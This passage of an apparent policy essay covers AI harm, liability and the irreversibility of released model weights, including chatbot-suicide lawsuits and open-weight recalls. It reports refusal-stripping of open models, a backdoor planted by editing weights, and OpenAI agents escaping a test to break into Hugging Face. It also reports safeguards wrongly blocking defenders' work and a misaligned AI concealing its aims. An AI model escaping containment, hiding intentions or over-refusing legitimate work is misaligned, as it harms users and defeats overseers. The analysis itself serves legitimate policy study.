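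The Raines blame OpenAI's design choices. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm, and that OpenAI replaced the refusal in May 2024 with an instruction to stay in the conversation and let the user feel heard. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also say OpenAI could already have stopped dangerous conversations with the technology it used to block requests for copyrighted material. If so, the precaution would have taken little extra effort, which would make negligence easier to show.

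OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). It also blames his "misuse" of the product, because its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original lawsuit quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

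The Raines therefore have much better evidence than Derek Mobley has against Workday, but they still have to prove causation. Curl and Rozenshtein note that psychological harm is hard to attribute to AI because many other things affect mental health. Suppose 200 people in a group would have died by suicide anyway, and 300 do so after a chatbot becomes popular there. The chatbot has caused 100 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one of the 300 is one in three. If nothing distinguished the cases, none of the 300 families would receive anything, just as the polluting factory pays nothing when it probably did not cause any given cancer. Transcripts may help to distinguish the cases.

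An earlier case ended without resolving the question. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her fourteen-year-old son became attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. The company had argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the judge was not prepared to hold that it was.

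Lawyers disagree about how much else the judge decided. Product liability law covers products but not services, so a company that sells a service can avoid strict liability. National Law Review reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations concerned its design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as open. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a judge at that stage decides only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so other developers learned little about what they would owe for a similar death.

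In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims among the first eight, over people aged 16 to 48. By December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, and OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

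State governments may have an easier case. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight lawsuits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state that sues over a misleading claim may not need to prove that the chatbot caused any particular death.

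Lawsuits over social media suggest that juries will hold companies liable for harmful design. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarded millions of dollars, and that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026. Meta expects to win on appeal. But in an online gambling case, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. Under such a law, someone who suffered years of delusions because of a chatbot, but no bodily injury, might have no product liability claim.

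Some of the families also want a court to protect other children. The Raines have asked for an order requiring OpenAI to verify every user's age (Law Commentary, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*). The parents of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old who died in Lebanon in April 2026, want children's access restricted until ChatGPT's safety has been independently verified (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Those restrictions would be a rule in advance for other children, although the parents could ask for them only after their son had died.

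Lawmakers could easily overlook these deaths if they sorted AI systems by intended use. In the HALF benchmark, Mekky and colleagues put mental health assessment in the severe tier and general-purpose chatbots in the mild tier, partly because chatbot users can look elsewhere for information. The Raines allege that the chatbot their son used for homework became his therapist. That would move the same product from the mild tier to the severe tier without any change in how OpenAI sold it.

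### Intimate images without consent

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

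Grok is a closed model, so its owner could change it within days. But changing it did not remove the images it had already made, which anyone could save and post again. A woman who has had an image of herself removed may have to keep searching for copies for years.

Whether removal works depends on how many new copies people make from each copy of an image before a platform removes it. If this average, *r*, is 1.5, then 100 copies lead to 150 more, and those to 225, even though the platform removes every copy it hears about. If *r* is 0.5, the 100 copies lead to 50 and then 25, and the image gradually disappears from the platforms. Faster removal lowers *r*, as does software that recognises a known image when someone tries to upload it again.

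The TAKE IT DOWN Act is meant to do both. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish someone's intimate images without consent, whether real or forged with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. An image that thousands of people are sharing can spread widely in that time, and a slightly edited copy may not count as identical. The duty also does not cover copies saved on private phones.

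The Act's text leaves enforcement to prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission, although Curl and Rozenshtein write that it lets victims sue the people who make or share such images. A victim who wants compensation must use another law, and the culprit may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages. The person who posts the image may therefore have little to fear from a lawsuit, though the company that supplied the tool might have more.

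Preventing people from making the images would avoid most of these problems, and the European Union has now banned AI-generated intimate imagery. Such a ban does little harm, because the images have hardly any legitimate use. The harder task is wording the ban so that it does not also cover swimwear advertisements or medical illustrations.

### Wrongful arrest after a false match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. Facial-recognition software had matched his driving licence photograph to poor-quality footage of a man stealing watches from a shop. The police held him for about thirty hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

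The legal consequences of a false arrest are mostly reversible, because officials can drop the charges and clear the record. Williams cannot get back the thirty hours he spent in custody, and his daughters will probably always remember the arrest. Detroit paid him $300,000 in a 2024 settlement, about $10,000 for each hour. Some people would consider that adequate, so the harm may be compensable even though part of it is permanent.

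The settlement also requires Detroit police to find independent evidence before arresting someone identified by facial recognition. That change took more than four years. In the meantime, in February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, after another false match. The prospect of paying Williams had evidently not made them careful enough to avoid a second wrongful arrest.

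Curl and Rozenshtein report that by 2023 US police had run nearly a million searches with facial recognition software from one company, Clearview AI. Massachusetts restricts police use of facial recognition, and some cities have banned their agencies from using it. Detroit's rule is less drastic than a ban because detectives can still use the software to find leads. The rule would be worth having even if it prevented only a few arrests a year.

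### Why permanence needs a second condition

The argument that permanence is enough to require prior approval runs as follows:

1. Death is irreversible.
2. If a product can cause irreversible harm, its maker should need government approval before selling it.
3. Cars, ladders, swimming pools and peanuts can all kill people.
4. Makers of cars, ladders, swimming pools and peanuts should therefore need government approval before selling them.

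Few people would accept the conclusion. The first and third premises are plainly true, so the second must be wrong or incomplete. The law mostly deals with accidental deaths after they happen, through damages and deterrence, as it does with heater fires.

But the argument refutes only the case for requiring prior approval. The law sets rules to prevent fatal accidents as well as letting courts deal with them afterwards. American carmakers can sell a new model without government approval, but they must certify that it meets federal safety standards, and drivers need licences. Curl and Rozenshtein make the more modest claim that prevention is worth more when a harm is hard or impossible to reverse. They add that preventive rules risk being too broad for a technology with as many uses as AI. A warning label or a duty to keep records may be justified where a licence would not be.

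Expensive rules need a further reason. Scale is the most obvious one, but it can't be sufficient either. If a product gives each of its 500 million users a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, about 500 of them will die each year. But about 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and the government still does not approve each model of car.

The number of people a single fault can harm at once may be a better reason for rules in advance. A badly assembled ladder endangers only the few people who climb it, whereas the sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached users all over the world within two days. If an update makes a chatbot more dangerous to people in crisis, it does so for all of them at once, and many could be hurt before anyone has grounds to sue. Drugs pose a similar risk, and governments require approval for them, partly because patients cannot judge the dangers themselves.

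Failure of deterrence is the other possible justification for a rule, and it could apply even if a harm is rare and its victims unconnected. It fits anonymous image abuse well. It may also fit chatbot deaths if courts decide that ChatGPT is a service or that families cannot prove causation, but no court has yet ruled on the merits, so it is too early to tell. OpenAI has already introduced parental controls and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-eighteens, according to Thubron. The threat of liability has evidently had some effect, though only after Adam Raine's death.

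### A thousand deaths, together or apart

Suppose a chatbot causes 100 deaths a year for ten years, each in a different town, and a faulty update to hospital software kills 1,000 people in one night. A court values each death at $10 million, so the total is $10 billion in both cases. The company responsible in each case has $4 billion in assets.

| | Separate deaths | One event |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if nobody intervenes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
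| Deaths if the company fixes the fault after two years | 200 | 1,000 |
| Damages owed at once | $1 billion a year | $10 billion |
| Share the company can pay from its assets | All of the first year's | 40 percent |
| How easily people notice | Perhaps not for years | By the next morning |

Each death is equally permanent, so permanence can't explain why anyone would treat the two cases differently. A mother who loses her son loses as much in either case. The cases differ in what people can still do after the first death. When the deaths are spread out, people can treat the early ones as a warning and save up to 800 others. After the hospital disaster, there are no later victims of that event to save.

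Liability also deters a company less when the harm comes in a single event. If the event has a 10 percent chance of happening, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $400 million because it cannot lose more than its assets. A precaution that costs $600 million and removes the risk would be worthwhile for society, but the company would lose money by taking it. If the families could prove their cases, the chatbot company would expect to pay $1 billion in the first year alone, so it would take a precaution at the same price.

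A harm made up of separate, independent deaths is easier to correct only if someone is looking for it, and that condition is hard to meet. About 49,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, and 100 more would raise the total by only 0.2 percent, too little to stand out from the usual variation. If nobody notices, the separate deaths can continue well past the tenth year and outnumber those from the disaster.

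The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how many separate causes a court must examine. In February 2026, an eighteen-year-old killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after killing her mother and half-brother at home. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April and thirty more in September. Eight months before the attack, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account for gun violence, and the company closed it without telling the police. All the suits concern that decision. The plaintiffs allege that public relations officials overruled investigators who wanted to refer the case, which OpenAI denies. A court's finding about what happened could help resolve all 37 suits.

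Even a single event can raise separate questions, though. After a man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly because ChatGPT had fed his delusions, representatives of the two estates sued OpenAI in different courts. OpenAI tried to have one of the suits thrown out. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused in April 2026 because whether the chatbot caused the killing is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the suicide.

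### Rights that money does not restore

All of this assumes that society may accept some permanent harm if preventing it would mean giving up too much. Someone who believes in strong individual rights would object that people have a right not to be killed, jailed without cause or sexually humiliated, and that compensation afterwards does not make even one violation acceptable. The EU's AI Act is close to this view, since it does not treat outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

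In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why a society should not let people violate one another's rights as long as they pay full compensation. One of his answers was that everyone would live in fear, because a man who knew that strangers could break his arm would dread it even if he knew they would compensate him. Another was that nobody can compensate a person who has been killed.

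The objection is persuasive for deliberate harm. A man who makes a sexual image of a colleague has used her without her consent, and no social benefit counts in his favour. The law can forbid this in advance, without waiting to see whether it happens to thousands of people. Arrest is similar. American police must have probable cause before they arrest anyone, and this rule protects each person individually.

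Accidents are harder for the rights view to handle. Every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it. If imposing any such risk violated a right, nobody could drive, and Nozick accepted that a free society could hardly prohibit every risky action. Defenders of the rights view must therefore say how likely the harm has to be, or how carelessly the person has to act, before a risk violates a right. A chatbot that helps millions of people and endangers a few raises the same problem. The rights view gives a stronger reason to take precautions than weighing harms against benefits would, but for accidents it also needs a condition about likelihood or carelessness.

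### Irreparable injury

Courts can already act before harm occurs, even when it threatens only one person, by issuing an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 US Supreme Court decision, someone seeking an injunction before trial must show that they are likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The balance of hardship between the parties and the public interest must also favour the injunction.

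"Irreparable" here means roughly that damages paid later would not be an adequate remedy, which is closer to compensability than to reversibility. A factory that can use the damages to replace a broken machine has not suffered an irreparable loss, but a person whose private photograph is published may have. The harm does not have to be large. A woman who learns that a former partner is about to post intimate images of her has a good claim to irreparable injury, even though she is the only victim.

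To meet the test, the claimant must show a high probability of harm, not merely a possibility. She must also know about the threat in time and be able to name someone for the court to restrain. Adam Raine's parents could not have asked for an order to protect him, because they did not know what he was discussing with ChatGPT.

A person who has been injured cannot always get a court order that protects others. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not seek an injunction against the use of chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Detroit could have made the same argument against Robert Williams, who got the new police rules because the city agreed to them. A legislature can require independent evidence before an arrest, or safeguards for children who use chatbots,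 without knowing who the next victim will be.

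## Released model weights

A court order to stop a harm is useful only if the person it names can obey it. OpenAI and Anthropic could withdraw their closed models within days, but a developer that has published a model's weights may be unable to withdraw them even if it wants to.

### What happens after publication

Developers usually publish weights by uploading the files to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Deleting the files from the site later stops new downloads there but doesn't remove copies that people have already made.

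Some people who have copies of the weights upload them to other websites or share them through peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers send each other pieces of a file and there is no central server to shut down.

Many users also alter the model, for example by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning) or compressing it to fit a smaller computer. A website can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file, but changing even one weight produces a different hash. To find altered copies, the website has to rely on weaker clues, such as the name the uploader chose. The changes can be tiny. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, researchers planted a hidden flaw in a model by changing about 0.02 percent of its weights.

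Finally, people can run the model offline, where the developer can neither monitor them nor send them a fix. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and alerted Moonshot but heard nothing back. Even if Moonshot had quickly released a fix, it would have reached only the people who chose to install it, and anyone who wanted to exploit the flaw could have kept the old version.

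### Attempts at withdrawal

*How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) describes an early attempt to withdraw a released model, GPT-4chan, which its creator had trained to write hate speech in the style of the 4chan forum. Hugging Face eventually took it down, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and it stayed available elsewhere. Even if 99 percent of those copies had later been deleted, about 15 would have remained, and any of their owners could have uploaded the model again.

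Four better-known models have had similar histories.

| Model | What its owner removed | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA (2023) | Some copies on websites, through copyright complaints | Copies on peer-to-peer networks |
| Microsoft's WizardLM-2 (2024) | The official download pages | Copies that users uploaded again |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2024) | The official page of Runway, one of the companies behind the model | Identical copies and many altered versions |
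| Google's Gemma (2025) | Access through AI Studio, a Google website | The official downloads and Google's service for developers |

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a peer-to-peer link to the weights on 4chan. Because Meta had given nobody permission to redistribute the files, it could send copyright complaints to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the peer-to-peer network had no operator to receive a complaint. By mid-March, a programmer had released free software for running the smaller versions on a laptop.

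Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, which its researchers published on 15 April 2024 and withdrew within about a day because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. That was still too late to recall the weights, whereas OpenAI protected future users from the flattering GPT-4o update even though it took about five days to notice and reverse it. Microsoft also had little legal ground to object to copies, because it had released the weights under an irrevocable, standard open-source licence that allows them. The model might have passed the test, however, so the failed recall may have done no harm.

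In August 2024, Runway removed the page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had been public for almost two years. It gave no public explanation. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory had found images of child sexual abuse in the model's training data and recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing versions without added safeguards. By the time Runway removed the page, other users had built many altered versions, and an identical copy of the original was soon back on Hugging Face.

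Google stopped offering Gemma through AI Studio but did not try to withdraw the weights, although the case is sometimes described as a recall. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that the model invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google replied that it had intended Gemma for developers, and that other people had been using AI Studio to ask it factual questions. Ending access there probably meant that fewer people would read such falsehoods, even though anyone could still download the model.

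In each of these cases, the owner could remove only the copies it controlled or those a website agreed to take down. But the cases are few, and none of the owners had the help of a court or the police. A determined government could make published weights harder to find.

### Safeguards that have to survive release

If developers can't recall a model, they may still be able to make it safe enough to leave in circulation. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A closed provider can also filter questions and answers, but those filters run on the provider's computers and do not come with the weights.

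Training a model to refuse has proved a weak safeguard once other people hold the weights. In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with one popular technique for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024 (carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). CBS News later found more than 8,000 in a similar search.

The counts show how easily people can get such models, but they are weak evidence of harm. One original model can lead to dozens of listings, some of which may have hardly any users. Researchers can't survey private use, because the models run on people's own computers. NPR found anecdotes, including one about a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. It also found legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist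 attacks.

Safeguards can also fail by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for something else. Standard tests often missed the change.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtering documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation. The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics than an unfiltered model, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

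The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back into the filtered models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed after a tenth as much training or less. This is encouraging, but the models were small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who could not have found the information themselves.

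Filtering may be harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge that helps a programmer repair a flaw often helps an attacker exploit it. Chinese developers have tried anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut back Hy4's hacking abilities before releasing the model in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded an AI safety company, told them that removing hacking material from training is cost-effective but that no current method eliminates the risk.

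A developer can also estimate how dangerous its model would be if the safeguards failed completely. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a capable attacker by training the larger model, which has about 117 billion weights, to perform as well as possible on tasks relevant to biological threats and on hacking exercises. They gave it web access for the biology tasks and a coding environment for the hacking.

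Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results.

The design is sensible because it tests the model an attacker could have, instead of the well-behaved official download. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it could use only the methods available in 2025. People who hold the weights can keep improving the model for years with better tools and data. A provider of a closed model can repeat its tests every few months and restrict the model if the results get worse, whereas a developer that publishes weights has to predict those later results before release.

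### Irreversible releases and irreversible harms

The leaked LLaMA files are still in circulation, and hardly anyone worries about them now. In June 2023, two US senators warned Meta that people could use the model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Criminals can use AI for all of these today, but they have little reason to choose LLaMA when much better models are free. The leak was irreversible, but the files now add almost no risk.

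An old model can still cause harm after better ones are released. The Stanford researchers described Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit images, although newer versions existed. Some users preferred it because it had fewer restrictions. It could therefore keep contributing to abuse, and some of the damage to the people in the images is permanent.

Whether a release matters also depends on how soon someone else would publish a similar model. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. A common estimate for 2026 is roughly four months, though some estimates are six or more.

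Suppose a new open-weight model would help criminals steal an extra $5 million a month, and another developer will publish an equally capable one four months later. Blocking the first model would prevent at most $20 million of theft. A rule that stops both developers would prevent more, but only until a third, perhaps in another country, publishes a similar model. A rule that covers a single country may therefore delay the harm by only a few months.

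A few months can still be useful if defenders act in that time. When a closed model is the first to find a new kind of software flaw, companies can search their own systems and repair them before attackers have an open model that can find it too. Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese company Z.AI alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. These warnings reduced the harm the weights could do, although Z.AI could not have recalled the weights once they were published.

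Judging releases by marginal risk can miss a large cumulative increase, because each release changes the comparison for the next. Suppose every new open-weight model is 10 percent more useful to attackers than the best tool they already have. Each increase looks small, but after twelve releases attackers' best tool is about three times as useful as it was at the start. A regulator that considered only the latest increase would never object. To detect the cumulative increase, it would also have to compare each new model with a fixed starting point.

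Evidence that criminals use a model doesn't show its marginal risk. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. That is a real harm, but measuring what the model added would require an estimate of how many of the attacks the hackers could have carried out with other tools.

### Controls that remain

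Even after a developer loses control of a model's weights, others can still limit some of what people do with them. Hugging Face, for example, can restrict or delete models that people have made for harmful purposes. This probably deters casual users more than determined ones. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that he is working to keep the tool accessible in case websites take such models down.

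Hardware also limits who can run released models. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes, even if each weight takes only half a byte. Few people own a machine that large, so most would have to rent one from a cloud company, which can check customers' identities and close their accounts. This control is strongest for the largest models, which are often the most capable. It will weaken as hardware gets cheaper and developers fit more ability into smaller models.

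Governments also retain considerable control over commercial use. A company that runs a medical chatbot built on an open-weight model can switch off the chatbot, just as OpenAI can switch off ChatGPT. A court can order the company to do so, and injured patients can sue. Ordinary correction can therefore still work for many legitimate products, even when nobody can recall the underlying model. It fails mainly against people who run a model privately, ignore the law and are hard to identify.

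Those people are also the least likely to respect a licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models, the successors to LLaMA, prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues note reports that Chinese users adapted one of the models for military purposes.

Export controls have a similar limit. The order against Fable 5 worked only because Anthropic ran the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The supply of advanced chips for training is one chokepoint that still exists before publication. China's commerce ministry has proposed a different control, a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

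Other controls apply to the services and materials an attacker needs after using a model. Harris points out that someone who uses a model to write propaganda still needs social networks or messaging services to spread it, and someone trying to make a biological weapon may need a supplier of synthetic DNA. Platforms and suppliers can look for suspicious activity without knowing which model the person used.

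### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry's campaign to defend open weights to this release. US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA, published an open letter urging Washington not to ban open weights. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. OpenAI signed after the launch (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Days earlier, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a cautious position (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

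Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that released weights leave the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Its signatories argue that open weights nevertheless lower costs, increase competition and let customers own the systems they depend on. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outside researchers can find and repair faults in models they can inspect.

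Some argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to CBS News, when Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified some of its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. The episode shows that open weights can matter in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that defenders will always need them, because providers of closed models could give trusted investigators less restricted versions.

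NVIDIA says that people can misuse any advanced AI system, so the risks "are not unique to open systems" (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). The attack on Hugging Face supports this point, because the agents ran on closed models. But OpenAI could shut its own agents down, so the attack doesn't rebut the argument about recall. The signatories also want protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable if someone can still withdraw the model once the harm has been demonstrated, but with published weights it may be too late to act by then.

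Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and thinks the tests would have to be global to work.

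His main disagreement with the signatories is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He doubts that it necessarily does, particularly in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence could take years. If he is right, publishing the same model to everyone would benefit attackers first. The signatories' argument fits software better, since a company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it.

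Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would face less competition if governments restricted open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics warn of regulatory capture, meaning that large companies could use safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. But NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, and several other signatories rent out computers or build products with open models. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but both sides agree on the claim that matters most here, that nobody can recall released weights.

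Amodei's position could amount to a near-ban in practice. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten observes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a model with a dangerous ability failed the test, and developers could not publish models that failed, they would soon be unable to publish the best open models. Amodei leaves open what should happen to a model that fails, and mentions that researchers may find ways to make such models safer.

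Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, offers a stricter test in *Responsibility follows control*. He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence for a "yes" to two questions:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of just moving the release to another country or website?

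For everything else, he would give duties to whoever still has control. Developers would test their models, websites would verify where files came from, companies that build products would limit what the model can do, and users would answer for deliberate misuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed his threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

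The first question is a test of marginal risk and rightly excludes many models, but the second could exclude too many. If an equally dangerous foreign model is always four months away, each government can conclude that blocking its own developers would achieve little, and all of them will allow the release. Governments acting together might reach a different conclusion, which is one reason Amodei wants even China to take part in testing. Buytaert's demand for clear evidence can also be met only if someone has looked for it, so the duty to test would have to apply well below the threshold for blocking a release.

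Alexander is neutral about open weights and would wait. He expects small disasters to come before large ones, and thinks governments that ignore warnings will overreact as soon as people get hurt. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that a small attack will prompt a ban. Hacking would probably alarm people even earlier. He makes an exception for an AI that turns against people, because it would try to hide its intentions until it was ready.

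His argument depends on how fast the danger grows. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If the danger doubles every four months, nine doublings take three years, and a government that needs a year to respond will act in time. If it doubles every month, the government will be three months too late. Even in the slower case, the danger would double three times between the first attack and the ban, and everything developers had published by then would stay in circulation.

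Alexander also acknowledges that, because bioterrorism is so rare, nobody may attempt a small attack during the short period when it would serve as a warning. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks both more frequent and more deadly. That is possible, but a policy that relies on it has no remedy if the first attack is large.

Özcan and colleagues propose acting earlier, with options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Most models could still be open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would be useful to science, the developer could let approved researchers download the weights or use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

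Approved downloads are the weakest part of the plan, because Meta tried something similar with LLaMA and lost control of the weights within about a week. If 500 laboratories each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39 percent. A sandbox largely avoids this risk because the weights stay with the developer. However, researchers have less freedom to alter the model and must trust the developer to keep the service running.

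Some Chinese companies have started to make similar distinctions. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which permission to offer a model online does not automatically include permission to publish its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). DeepSeek will test models without the filters that protect its online service. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model less capable than the strongest open-weight model in a given area of risk needs only to pass the ordinary safety evaluation. One that matches or exceeds it also needs approval from an internal committee before DeepSeek can publish the weights. DeepSeek appoints the committee, and nobody outside the company can yet enforce the policy.

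## Attempts to suppress dangerous knowledge after publication

Governments were trying to contain dangerous information long before anyone published model weights. They can stop someone from publishing it, make a publisher withdraw it, or control the materials needed to use it. In US law, an order or licensing rule that forbids speech in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome that presumption.

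### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American magazine with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. Over six months he toured weapons plants, interviewed government employees with official permission, and worked out a design for a hydrogen bomb. In February 1979 the editors sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy.

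The department replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats data on nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone creates it, even if the author has never seen a secret document. Judge Robert Warren halted publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* counts this among the few times an American court has stopped a periodical from publishing.

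In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But only five countries had one at the time, and he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get one sooner.

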